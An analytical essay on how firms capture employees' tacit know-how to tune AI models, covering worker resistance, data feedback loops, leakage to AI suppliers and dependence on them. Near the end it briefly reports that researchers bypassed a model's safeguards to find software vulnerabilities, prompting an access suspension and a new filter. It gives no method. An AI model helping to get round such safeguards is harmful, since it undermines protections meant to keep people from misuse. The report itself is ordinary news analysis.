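The episode is weak evidence about whether employees will withhold what they know. The petitioners were a small part of a workforce of tens of thousands. People may object to a keystroke logger because it captures private messages and passwords, regardless of what the data is used to train, and the leak gave them good reason to. The skill Meta wanted to capture, moving through menus and copying figures between windows, is tacit but common among office workers. A company that has trouble collecting this will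 have more trouble collecting the know-how that makes its best employees good.

*Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that some workers already hide their expertise from colleagues for fear that their companies will train AI on it. Some may be following advice like that of Matthew Call, a professor at Texas A&M University. *Hide Your Intelligence*, a critical essay, discusses a Wall Street Journal article in which he told workers to protect themselves from AI systems that record how they solve problems. Neither piece establishes how common such concealment is. If workers stop sharing what they know with each other, the firm loses more than training data, because that sharing also keeps them competent, as it did for the photocopier technicians who swapped war stories over lunch.

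### Whose work is it?

Employers can fairly reply that they paid for the work. Under the American "work for hire" doctrine, a firm owns what employees produce in their jobs, and American law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work generates. In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, half of those who hadn't heard about training on work data agreed that the employer should own what they produce, including recordings of how they do it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Hearing about such training raised the share who strongly disagreed from 6 to 11 per cent.

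Congress wrote that doctrine with reports and designs in mind, before anyone could make much use of a record of every click. Ekelhart and colleagues don't think either the company or the employee can claim the result outright. The company funds the systems and owes its clients confidentiality, and an employee's judgement develops with help from colleagues and customers. But employees have always taken their methods with them when they left, in their memory and notes, whereas an assistant that an employee has spent three years teaching stays with the company.

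Becker's account of who pays for training suggests a rough way to divide the claims. A company has a decent claim to what its agents know about its mixers and its repair shop, because it helped pay for that firm-specific skill. But the refund agent's way of calming an angry customer is largely general skill, so a company that trains a model on it gets something she paid for. If the model does it as well as she does, she can no longer get a return on that skill from the company. This division is hard to apply because one ticket usually contains both kinds of skill.

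Several scholars want the law to give workers stronger rights over their expertise and data. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policy directions, and The Hamilton Project describes the aim as discouraging "expertise theft". Ajunwa's *AI and Captured Capital* proposes treating workers' data as capital they have staked, along with a system for licensing it. The two refund agents' sale suggests that a right each worker sells alone could leave her with little more than she has now. The American actors' union bargained collectively instead, and its 2023 contract stops studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

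### Who teaches and who gains

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that senior professionals will rationally turn their own tacit knowledge into the data that trains their replacements, which they call the "codifier's curse". This can be reconciled with the seemingly opposite prediction from Cullen and colleagues, because the curse roughly describes what happens when everyone has settled into sharing. Once enough colleagues have taught the model, the refund agent protects very little by staying silent, and she may as well take whatever the company offers for her help.

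Employees also lose more by holding back as the tools get better. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that when work runs through an AI assistant, an employee who won't teach it may have to give up using it. If the refund agent never corrects the assistant's drafts, she will still be fixing the same mistake by hand next year.

Catalini and colleagues add a second worry, the "missing junior loop". People become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs will eventually run out of people who can check the AI's work. This prediction comes from a theoretical model. The support agents' experience is evidence against it, at least for a tool that only makes suggestions, since novices gained the most and some agents seem to have learned from the tool. A model that answers customers by itself would give novices nothing to learn from.

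The same study suggests that withholding will do the most damage when top performers do it. They taught the tool the most, but it did not measurably increase their output, so the employees with the most know-how to withhold also have the least reason to share it. Average willingness in a staff survey, even if high, is therefore a poor guide to whether they will cooperate. A company could lose the cooperation of only a tenth of its staff and still miss most of the know-how it wanted to capture.

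O'Connor thinks this gives experienced workers more leverage than they expect, and that companies whose staff distrust them will struggle. A company could offer a bonus, but an expert who accepts one this year still has to bargain next year with an employer that has the model she trained, so she would want a promise that lasts longer. Companies could also start with people near the end of their careers, who probably have little to fear from being replaced. Ford rehired veteran engineers to help train automated quality systems that weren't working well enough. But engineers who have been away from the factory for a few years will know less about the cars it makes now.

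## Do large firms gain an AI lead that feeds itself?

Suppose the appliance company wins over its best agents, and its model comes to handle refunds better than any competitor's. Competitors might catch up within a year or two, as they do with most improvements. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects such leads to grow, as he argued in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, an essay he posted on X on 14 June 2026.

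Nadella wants every company to build "token capital", meaning AI capability that it owns, alongside the knowledge, judgement and relationships of its people. In a passage quoted in e-Literate's *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* (2026), he describes a loop in which people improve how they work with AI, and each improved workflow produces better training data, which speeds up the accumulation of tacit knowledge that only their firm has. He calls this loop a "hill climbing machine". Hill climbing means making repeated changes and keeping the ones that score better against a goal. He writes that the loop, unlike most assets, "compounds", and that the firms that start first gain a lead that is "hard to replicate", whatever new models come out.

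Earlier that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he had said more bluntly, "Your moat as a company is your tacit knowledge." He admitted that the first wave of fine-tuning "kind of didn't work". He blamed a lack of tools and of any system for collecting the data, and he thinks companies now have both.

Microsoft sells those tools. In the same interview, Nadella described a plan to give every customer its own hill-climbing machine on Microsoft's systems, and agreed that customisation this deep is possible only with Microsoft's own models. e-Literate notes that Microsoft can still make a lot of money if AI models become a commodity, and that the vision needs AI designs that do not exist yet. Nadella may still be right about the tools, but if every company can buy the machine, any lead has to come from more records, better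 experts or an earlier start.

Know-how can also be "hard to replicate" without compounding. A competitor can't replicate what the model has learned about the company's own mixers, but it doesn't need to, because it sells other mixers and has its own tickets about them. Know-how unique to one firm gives it a lead only if its competitors' equivalent is worse, so Nadella's argument depends on the compounding.

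### How use becomes data and data becomes use

In a data feedback loop, using a system produces data that improves it, and the better system attracts more use. Google Maps, for example, predicts traffic better as more drivers use it, and better predictions bring in more drivers. In Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, the management scholar Andrei Hagiu calls many executives' belief that such a loop gives them an unbeatable edge "usually wrong".

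Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, work out when the loop speeds up and when it slows down. Each firm in their model has to guess the best way to produce, which changes over time, and every sale gives it a little information. A firm with more data guesses better and makes better products. It earns more on each one, so it produces more and collects more data. While data is scarce, the firm accumulates it faster and faster. Later, each addition helps less, because the firm's errors can't fall below zero and some of what it is predicting is random.

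A firm's stock of knowledge therefore grows slowly, then fast, then slowly again. A small firm can get stuck at the first stage because it has too little data to make good products and sells too few of them to collect much more. It may have to sell at a loss for a while to collect data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made a profit. Few firms in the model stay mid-sized for long.

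The fast stage appears only under certain conditions, and for some values of the model's parameters diminishing returns dominate from the start. When the fast stage does appear, it is temporary. In the long run the firms' growth looks much like growth from ordinary investment in machines, and data can sustain that growth only if the data feeds research and development.

An earlier version of the model gives the largest firms more of the benefit. In *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues (2019) matched simulated firms to the sizes of real American ones, then let all of them learn from data. The number of large firms rose, and the very largest grew substantially. They mostly chose round numbers for the model's settings, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

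### Ten times the data

Where the refund desk sits on that curve depends on how quickly errors fall as tickets pile up. A common pattern is

error = c × n⁻ᵇ

where n is the number of cases, c is a constant, and b sets how fast extra cases help. Suppose a small competitor has 50,000 usable tickets and its model gets 20 per cent of refunds wrong. The appliance company has 500,000 tickets of the same quality.

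| b | Errors with 50,000 tickets | Errors with 500,000 tickets | Data needed to halve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 6.3% | 4 times as much |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10.0% | 10 times as much |
| 0.1 | 20% | 15.9% | 1,024 times as much |

Ten times the data halves the error when b = 0.3 but cuts it by only about a fifth when b = 0.1. In the second case, no company could collect enough tickets to halve the error.

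In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's own sales records to measure how the accuracy of its sales forecasts changed with the number of products it sold and how long each had been on sale. In theory, errors should shrink with the square root of the amount of data in both cases. Forecasts did improve the longer a product had been on sale, but adding more products made almost no difference.

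A large retailer's main advantage is usually the number of products it sells, so this result weakens the idea that size alone makes a firm's AI better. A smaller firm can match a long sales history by waiting. But Amazon may sell so many products that adding more had long since stopped improving its forecasts, and a shop going from ten products to a thousand might still gain a lot. Forecasting sales is also a narrower task than handling an unhappy customer. A model could apply more of what it learns from mixers to kettles when handling customers than when forecasting demand, though much of that would be general knowledge that today's models already have.

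The formula also leaves out errors that no number of tickets would remove. When the loan officer's phone calls were missing from the bank's files, a thousand more files like them didn't help. Suppose 12 of the 20 points of error at the refund desk come from cues that nobody records. With b = 0.3, ten times as many tickets would halve only the other 8 points, so the appliance company would still get 16 per cent wrong. If the small competitor removes 8 of the 12 points by transcribing its calls, it gets 12 per cent wrong with a tenth of the tickets.

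Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues call a firm "data-savvy" if it collects a lot of data per sale. In their model, such a firm can start small and overtake a larger one that wastes its data, but only if it can pay for its early losses.

A small gap in accuracy can still be worth a lot. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of Mobileye, whose systems warn drivers of collisions. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy takes a moderate number of test miles and reaching 99.99 per cent takes vastly more, but that last improvement is what saves lives. An occasional mistake matters much less when a film service recommends something to watch. The refund desk is closer to the film service, since a wrong refund costs the company one mixer, but accuracy would matter more if the company wanted the model to decide refunds with nobody checking.

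### When half the data goes stale each year

The value of an early start, which Nadella stresses, depends on how long old data stays useful. Suppose a firm's data loses half its relevance each year as its products, prices and policies change. If the firm collects 100,000 tickets a year, it has those, plus the equivalent of 50,000 from last year, 25,000 from the year before, and so on. However long it has been in business, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 200,000 tickets, or two years' worth.

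A new firm of the same size has 100,000 tickets after one year and 150,000 after two, which is 75 per cent of the old firm's stock. With b = 0.3, its error rate after two years would be about 9 per cent higher than the old firm's (for example, 10.9 wrong decisions in a hundred instead of 10). With b = 0.1, it would be about 3 per cent higher. If only a tenth of the data lost its relevance each year, the old firm could build up the equivalent of a million tickets, and the new firm would need about 13 years to reach 75 per cent of that.

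When data goes stale quickly, a large firm loses the advantage of having started first but keeps the advantage of size. A firm with a tenth of the customers collects 10,000 tickets a year and can never have more than 20,000 useful ones, so the larger firm will always have ten times as many.

Accountants treat data like software and write it off over three years, roughly 30 per cent a year. Farboodi and Veldkamp derive a rate that depends on the firm's circumstances:

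depreciation rate = 1 − 1 / (ρ² + σ²Ω)

Here Ω is the firm's stock of knowledge, measured by how precise its forecasts are, ρ is how strongly this year's conditions carry over into next year, and σ² is how much conditions change unpredictably. A firm loses a larger share of its knowledge each year when conditions change more, and also when it has more knowledge to begin with. If ρ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, a firm with Ω = 1 loses 20 per cent of its knowledge in a year, and a firm with Ω = 4 loses 50 per cent. Before either firm learns anything new, the leader goes from having four times as much knowledge as the other firm to having two and a half times as much.

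Some of the refund desk's know-how surely goes out of date faster than the rest. The tip about the bad batch of mixers is useful for a few weeks, while the agents' shared sense of which exceptions are fair may last for many years. The tacit part probably lasts longest, which supports Nadella's argument, since he says the loop accumulates that part.

### When a newcomer learns faster

A firm with less data can also win because it has more left to learn. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an established firm and a newcomer that compete on price for the same customers every year. Each firm's product is worth a fixed amount s to a customer, plus an amount f(N) that rises with the number of years N the firm has served the customers. The firm that wins one year has a better product the next, so it wins again and its lead keeps growing.

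That sounds like Nadella's argument, but the firm with more data at the start need not be the one that wins. What counts is how much each firm's learning would be worth from now on if it kept the customers, which is

L = (1 − δ) Σⱼ δʲ f(N + j)

where j counts the years from now and δ is what a dollar next year is worth today. The newcomer wins if its s + L is at least as large as the established firm's.

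Suppose the two products are equal apart from what each firm has learned from data. The established firm has learned all it can, and its product is worth 10 more to customers than it would be without data. The newcomer starts at zero but would gain 4 a year until it reached 16. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the newcomer's learning is worth as much as a constant 12.4, compared with the established firm's 10, and the newcomer wins from the first year. It has to sell below cost at first because its product starts out 10 worse. If a dollar next year is worth only 70 cents, the newcomer's learning is worth 7.1 and the established firm wins, so a newcomer with a better method also needs patient investors.

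In the model, the product gets better for everyone as the firm learns. But much of what a firm learns from a customer is useful only for that customer, as when a smart thermostat learns when one family goes to bed. This makes existing customers less likely to leave but does nothing to attract new ones. The refund desk's lessons would carry over to new customers. Hagiu and Wright judge in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects from data, where they exist, are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock customers in less.

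Some computer scientists think economists underrate this feedback loop. *Competing Bandits (2020)* argues that people who rely on diminishing returns have mostly studied learning without competition. When firms compete, customers go to the one that is slightly better, which then gets the next batch of data. In simulations, *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) found that even a small data advantage turned into a large gap in market share. A better algorithm could still win if enough customers picked a firm at random, but in some simulations with fewer such customers, a better algorithm made almost no difference.

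### Would better refunds sell more mixers?

All these models assume that customers respond to what the firm has learned. People use TikTok largely for its recommendations. But Hagiu and Wright point out that people buy a television for its picture and size, so a set that learns what its owners like to watch gives its maker little advantage. Similarly, few people choose a mixer because the company's refund staff have good judgement.

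A calculation from a different field can put rough numbers on this feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. It describes each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another, and multiplies the elasticities to get the strength of the loop. Progress speeds up by itself only if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1; otherwise, each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

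At the appliance company, 1 per cent more tickets cuts errors by about 0.3 per cent if b = 0.3. Suppose a 1 per cent fall in errors raises sales by 0.2 per cent, which is generous for refunds, and that tickets rise in step with sales. The strength of the loop is 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.06. A company that would have had ten times as many tickets as its competitor without any loop ends up with

10^(1 / (1 − 0.06)) ≈ 11.6

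times as many. The loop is real, but it does very little. Now take a video app that people choose for its recommendations, and suppose a 1 per cent fall in errors raises use by 2 per cent. The strength is 0.6, and the same tenfold advantage grows to more than 300-fold. Neither firm passes the test for growth that speeds up by itself, yet the app's competitors would be in serious trouble.

Most of what a company captures from its staff resembles the refund desk more than the video app, but in some trades customers pay for the captured judgement itself. If the small bank's model really could predict which applicants will repay, the bank could charge lower interest, attract more applicants and collect more repayment records. A larger share of its competitors' applicants would then be people it had turned down. An internal tool can also bring in business by cutting costs, which lets the company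 lower its prices, although handling refunds is a small part of the price of a mixer.

Nadella's loop also slows as the model improves, because most of its best training data comes from people correcting the model, and a better model gives them less to correct. If the refund desk handles 100,000 tickets a year, agents can correct the model at most 10,000 times when it gets 10 per cent wrong, and at most 5,000 times when it gets 5 per cent wrong. The remaining corrections should be more informative, because they concern unusual cases. The other tickets contain the model's own decisions, which are of little use for training unless the company also records how each case turned out.

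Cunningham and colleagues think feedback loops were not strong enough in September 2026 to speed up progress unaided, even in AI research, where better systems directly help to build their successors. They roughly estimate that each one-unit rise on an index of AI capability was making AI researchers about 9 per cent more productive, and that self-sustaining acceleration would need 15 per cent. That gain has been rising. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for a company's internal data.

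### AI and the growth of large firms

There is evidence that large firms have grown more with AI. Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used employees' CVs to measure how many people with AI skills each American firm hired in the 2010s. Firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, staff and market value, and most of this growth came from firms that were already large. To check that successful firms weren't simply hiring more AI staff because they could afford to, the researchers looked at firms with hiring links to universities that happened to produce many AI graduates, and found the same pattern.

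It is harder to say why the large firms gained more. They had more data, but they also had more money, better-known names to attract scarce specialists, and more products that could use the specialists' work. Each of these other advantages would produce the same pattern as the data loop. The study also covers a period when firms had to hire people to build AI. Today a firm without AI specialists can subscribe to a general model, so the need for specialists that held small firms back in 2015 is much weaker.

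The growth came mainly from new products, and Babina and colleagues found little sign that firms had become more efficient at making their existing ones. This fits Farboodi and Veldkamp's exception, in which data can sustain growth if it is used for research and development. For the appliance company, it suggests that the most valuable thing in the tickets may be the information about which mixers break and why, rather than the agent's judgement about refunds. If engineers use that information to design a better mixer, customers have a reason to buy it, and the new sales produce new tickets.

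If loops like Nadella's were already raising profits widely, the share of companies seeing an effect should be growing each year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reported that the share seeing any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent. This is evidence against a broad effect but much weaker evidence against a concentrated one, since the share would also stay flat if the gains were growing fast inside the same 37 per cent of companies. The survey also covers every use of AI, and most companies have so far bought general models without building any loop of their own.

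### What helps smaller and newer firms

Unlike a new company, an established one has to find and remove old tickets that reflect rules it has abandoned. This is easy when a rule changed on a known date, as with the cut in the refund window. It is much harder when practice drifted over ten years or when a code such as "goodwill" hides a lapsed arrangement between two departments. In simulations by Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, data-savvy newcomers overtook established firms sooner in fast-changing conditions, where new data is worth more.

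Better general models can also erase a company's data lead. Nuance's Dragon speech software used to learn each user's voice and became more accurate with use. Then researchers trained systems on large existing collections of speech, and these could transcribe new speakers with little or no practice. As Hagiu and Wright recount, many companies could now offer transcription, and years of users' recordings no longer protected any company from competitors. Bloomberg's financial model also lost its lead on several tests to better general models.

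General models don't always help the smaller firm, though. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) points out that when AI needs less data, more firms can reach any given level of performance, but the firms with the most data may be the only ones to reach the level at which a product becomes usable. For example, a company might let a refund model decide alone once it gets fewer than 6 per cent of cases wrong. The two refund models get 20 and 10 per cent wrong. If a new general model halves those rates to 10 and 5 per cent, only the larger firm can take its staff off refunds. If the next one halves them again, to 5 and 2.5 per cent, both firms can do so.

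Hagiu and Wright find much the same in their model when both firms learn in the same way and the established firm is ahead. An improvement that brings both firms closer to the point where data first becomes useful helps the leader. Once both are learning, one that brings them closer to the point where more data stops helping helps the newcomer. Refund handling is probably near that second point, because general models do it well without any of a firm's tickets. Tasks that general models still do badly, such as judging when to hold back, may be at the stage that favours firms with a lot of records.

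Cheaper tuning should help small firms too, but a low running cost doesn't make a tuned model cheap to get. Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* quotes Optimizely, whose tuned model beat GPT-6.1 Sol at writing code for A/B tests and cost about a fifteenth as much per successful result. Microsoft's engineers set up its tuning service one company at a time, and the first customers included EY, McKinsey and Bristol Myers Squibb. EY plans to give its tuned tax adviser to 75,000 professionals.

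Costs like these favour large firms even where their data gives them no advantage. If preparing the records, building the tests and tuning the model costs 300,000 dollars, that is 4 dollars for each of EY's 75,000 tax professionals, but 2,000 dollars for each professional at a firm with 150. This is an ordinary economy of scale, and unlike the advantage from a data loop, it shrinks as the price of tuning falls. A large firm also depends less on any one employee's goodwill, because others probably know much of what that person knows.

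Nadella told Stratechery that a firm's most important intellectual property may be its private tests, in which it records what good output looks like. The firm revises these tests after each failure and uses them to choose between competing models. They need less scale than the rest of the process because a good test depends more on sound judgement than on volume. If the refund agent took five minutes over each case, she could grade a thousand of them in about two weeks, so a company with one excellent agent could do this as well as a company with five hundred average ones. However, it would depend on her staying and being candid about why each answer was right.

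## Who keeps the captured knowledge: the firm, its AI supplier or its rivals?

Once the refund agent has graded a thousand cases, the appliance company can use the file of her grades to tune a model without her help, and so can anyone else who gets the file. The management scholars Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander described the general problem in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology* (1992). A firm grows by copying what it does well. Simplifying its know-how and writing it down makes copying easier, both for the firm and for its competitors.

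Zander and Kogut's 1995 study of Swedish manufacturing innovations, *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, is more reassuring. Firms transferred a capability faster if it was easy to codify and teach, but how soon competitors imitated it depended mainly on how many of them already knew the manufacturing process and whether the innovator kept improving it.

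### A copy that nobody can read

A tuned model eases this dilemma in one respect. Anyone who reads a manual can remember it and use it in her next job, but nobody can read an adapter's weights, so the company can run exact copies at every support desk without any employee being able to memorize one. Written skills and agents' notes still leak as manuals do, and so do the rules that a model infers from experts and writes out, as GPT-4o did with the tutors.

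A thief doesn't need to understand the weights, though. An adapter of the size described earlier has 65,536 numbers for each block it modifies. If it modifies 200 blocks and stores each number in two bytes, it takes up about 26 megabytes, no more than a few phone photographs. To use it, the thief also needs the model it was made for, which is free to download if it is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the weights. If the model runs only on a supplier's computers, the stolen file is nearly useless.

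Competitors can also copy a model without stealing anything, by sending it questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The refund model is hard to copy this way because it answers only people who have bought a mixer, so a competitor would have to buy many mixers to collect enough answers. A tax adviser model that a firm sells to clients is much more exposed, since anyone who pays can ask it thousands of questions. So the firms that sell the captured judgement itself have the most to gain from a data feedback loop, but their models are also the easiest to distil.

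### Leaking value and paying twice

Nadella worries more about the AI supplier. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he said that a firm has no sovereignty if it can't embed its tacit knowledge in the weights of a model it controls, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). He said such a firm is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere", and called the location of the data centre the least important thing.

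The remark confuses dependence on a supplier with losing knowledge to it. A company without its own model weights may find it hard to leave its supplier, but the supplier gains the company's knowledge only if it keeps what the company sends and learns something from it.

Nadella explained how he thinks this happens in "The Reverse Information Paradox", an essay he posted on 12 July. The title refers to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for nothing, so the seller is at risk. Nadella argues that with AI the buyer is at risk, because a company must reveal how it operates to get useful results from a model. In his view, companies therefore give up knowledge as well as money in exchange for intelligence. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their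 own know-how* (2026) quotes his list of what leaks: "the prompts people write, the tools agents use, and especially the corrections people make". It also notes that he neither estimates how much value moves this way nor offers a method for measuring it.

Corrections are a reasonable concern, since a supplier would want to train on a rejected draft paired with an accepted reply. But a correction helps a competitor only if the supplier keeps it and trains on it, the lesson survives among those from millions of other users, and the competitor asks a question that brings it out. The refund agent's correction about a bad batch of mixers would be useless to a company that sells other mixers. Her habit of asking what the machine was used for would help everyone a little, but competitors' agents probably have it too. The risk is greater with know-how that applies across an industry. If a bank's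 corrections taught a general model to recognise applicants who won't repay, every other bank could use the lesson.

Nolan's *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (2026) notes that Microsoft sells the kind of private environment Nadella recommends. Alex Karp, who makes a similar argument, runs Palantir, which also sells one. Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* observes that Microsoft helped build the trap Nadella describes.

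### What suppliers promise

Several suppliers' business terms rule out training on customers' data. Reddit's advertising terms bar the language model companies it works with from training on advertisers' material. Documentation for a connector between Claude and HubSpot, which makes customer-management software, says that Anthropic doesn't train on data shared through it, with exceptions such as when customers opt in or give feedback. A company could easily overlook the feedback exception. A support agent who clicks a "bad answer" button and types what the reply should have been may be sending the supplier a correction that the terms would otherwise protect.

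A supplier can also learn from customers without training a model on anything they write. Tom Chavez, who runs a company that sells privacy and consent software and so has an interest here as well, says in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (2026) that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated customer data to improve its services and add features. This summer OpenAI published a study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sorted by task and job title and matched to the organisations' financial results. Such a study could show a supplier that refund work is common and pays well to automate, which would help it decide whether to sell a refund product itself, but it won't reveal how the refund agent decides a case.

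One of Chavez's examples comes from mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent most of a year on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says that rumours of a breakthrough led it to put about 10,000 AI agents on the problem. It announced a solution on 8 September, the day after Buckmaster posted his results. At first it said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its tools had helped improve its models. Two days later, after an internal review, it ruled this out for Buckmaster's prompts.

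If OpenAI is right, nothing leaked through the model, and a rumour about where two people were working was enough. But only OpenAI could check this, and a company that suspected its supplier of learning from its prompts would also have to rely on the supplier to check.

An AI supplier that promises not to train on a firm's data may still keep that data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it began retaining customer data for 30 days, which it said it needed to do to detect attacks and study ways around its safeguards. CMOtech UK reported that the rule also covered customers who reached the model through other companies' services, and that Anthropic said it would not train on the data. In its statement on the US government's order that month, Anthropic admitted that the change had "real costs for us with customers". By September it was offering safeguards that it said could protect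 business data as effectively as keeping none of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Customers got better terms within three months, but they had no say in the original change and had to accept it if they wanted the newest model.

### When the contract ends

If a company tunes a supplier's model, the supplier usually keeps the tuned model on its own computers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the company cleans and uploads its data and the supplier charges for the tuning and for each use of the model. The supplier never hands over the underlying weights, because they are its main asset.

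A contract may therefore give the appliance company sole use of its tuned model without letting it take the model elsewhere. When the contract ends, the company keeps its tickets, its agents' corrections and its tests, and can use them to tune another model, but the adapter is no longer useful to it. Even customers who license Microsoft's weights can't move them out of Microsoft's cloud. The company should care more about whether it could immediately run the tuned model elsewhere than about who owns it on paper.

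### Other ways out of the firm

Firms were losing know-how long before they had AI suppliers, mostly through departing staff. If the refund agent moves to a competitor, she can't take the ticket log, but she can grade the competitor's cases. That would put her general skill and her feel for the appliance trade into its model, but her knowledge of her old employer's repair shop would be useless there. The competitor wouldn't have to hire her permanently for this.

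AI suppliers also buy know-how directly. They pay doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers, often through contractors, to write good answers and grade a model's attempts. A retired underwriter who does this teaches a general model much of what her former employer may have hoped to keep. Her contract with the insurer can protect its files, but it can do little to stop her from sharing her judgement. Once the next general model has learned that judgement, her former employer and its rivals can all buy access to it.

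Employees may also give know-how away while trying to do their jobs well. In *Stop Training Your Competitor's AI*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, Shawn Ogunseye imagines an engineer in Lagos who explains to ChatGPT why a certain pressure threshold works better in humid conditions. He says her insight becomes part of a global model, but gives no evidence that any such insight has reached a competitor. Business terms that forbid training should prevent this. The risk is greater when staff use personal accounts, which often have looser terms, so a company that bans AI tools may leak more if its staff keep using their own.

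Software vendors and consultants serve many competitors at once, and some deliberately pool what they learn. On 1 July 2026, HubSpot published terms with separate settings for using customers' data to improve its AI models and for adding it to a commercial dataset built from many customers' accounts. Customers objected, and HubSpot withdrew the terms four days later. In legal software, Harvey and Thomson Reuters have both tuned OpenAI's models on legal data and sell the resulting assistants to lawyers. One assistant, CoCounsel, learned from about 30,000 legal questions that lawyers and engineers had refined over six months. A law firm that buys such a product benefits from other lawyers' know-how, as do competitors that buy it.

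Firms can gain from pooling data with rivals. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, model firms that win customers by making more accurate predictions, and show that there is always a sharing contract that leaves every firm better off. In one version, each firm receives just enough data for every firm's accuracy to rise by the same percentage, so none gains market share at another's expense.

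Suppose two appliance companies each have 50,000 tickets and get 20 per cent of refunds wrong, and that errors fall as in the earlier example with b = 0.3. If they pool all their tickets, both get about 16 per cent wrong, and the number of correct decisions rises by nearly 5 per cent. If one of them has 500,000 tickets instead, it takes all of the smaller company's tickets and gives back only about 2,000. Each company's correct decisions then rise by 0.3 per cent, which hardly justifies the legal fees. This fits the finding by Colin-Mourre and colleagues that sharing helps most when firms start with similar amounts of data. Their model assumes that every firm's records describe the same kind of customer, so it leaves out firm-specific know-how. Their contracts therefore suit the industry know-how that competitors already have in common.

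### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A supplier can also cut off access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

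Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds waited longer.

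The suspension of Fable 5 was a mild test of dependence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models were unaffected, and few companies can have built much on a model that had been available for three days. If the same order had covered a model that a company's refund desk had used for a year, with adapters and tested procedures built around it, the company would have had to move all of its refund work in an evening.

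Anthropic had also trained a new safety filter for the model that came back. The filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Axios quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Anthropic loosened the interventions in September.

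A second supplier might not have been enough. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company outside the United States can lose access to two American suppliers' models in the same week for the same reason.

### Keeping a replacement ready

Nadella had proposed a test of independence in his June essay. A company should be able to replace the "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise built up around it. How well it would pass depends on where it keeps that expertise:

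| Where the know-how is | If the supplier cuts the company off | If a competitor gets a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes and skills | Another model can use them | Can read and use them |
| Corrections and private tests | The company can tune another model with them | Can tune its own model with them |
| Adapter for a supplier's closed model | Stops working | Nearly useless without the supplier |
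| Adapter for an open-weight model | Keeps working on the company's own or rented computers | Works at once |

An open-weight model ends a company's dependence on a supplier, since no supplier can withdraw a file the company has already downloaded. But the company then has to guard the weights itself, without the protection against theft that comes with a supplier's locked model. Nolan reports that open-weight models account for 29 per cent of the traffic through a Vercel service that lets software developers choose between models. That figure counts requests from one company's customers and doesn't measure how much of their important work depends on those models. The best open-weight models remain some months behind the best closed ones, which probably matters little for handling refunds but more for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

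Suppliers' terms also limit what a firm can take with it when it switches models. At Davos, Nadella advised companies to use many models and build their own "by distilling these", which means training a new model on the answers of existing ones. But suppliers including OpenAI forbid customers to do this, as Sullivan points out in *Satya Nadella makes the case for AI independence*. Nadella finds the ban ironic, because the same companies rely on fair use to train on other people's writing. If customers won the right to distil, they could carry much of a tuned model's behaviour to a new one. Customers could then leave OpenAI and Anthropic more easily, and Microsoft would gain business.

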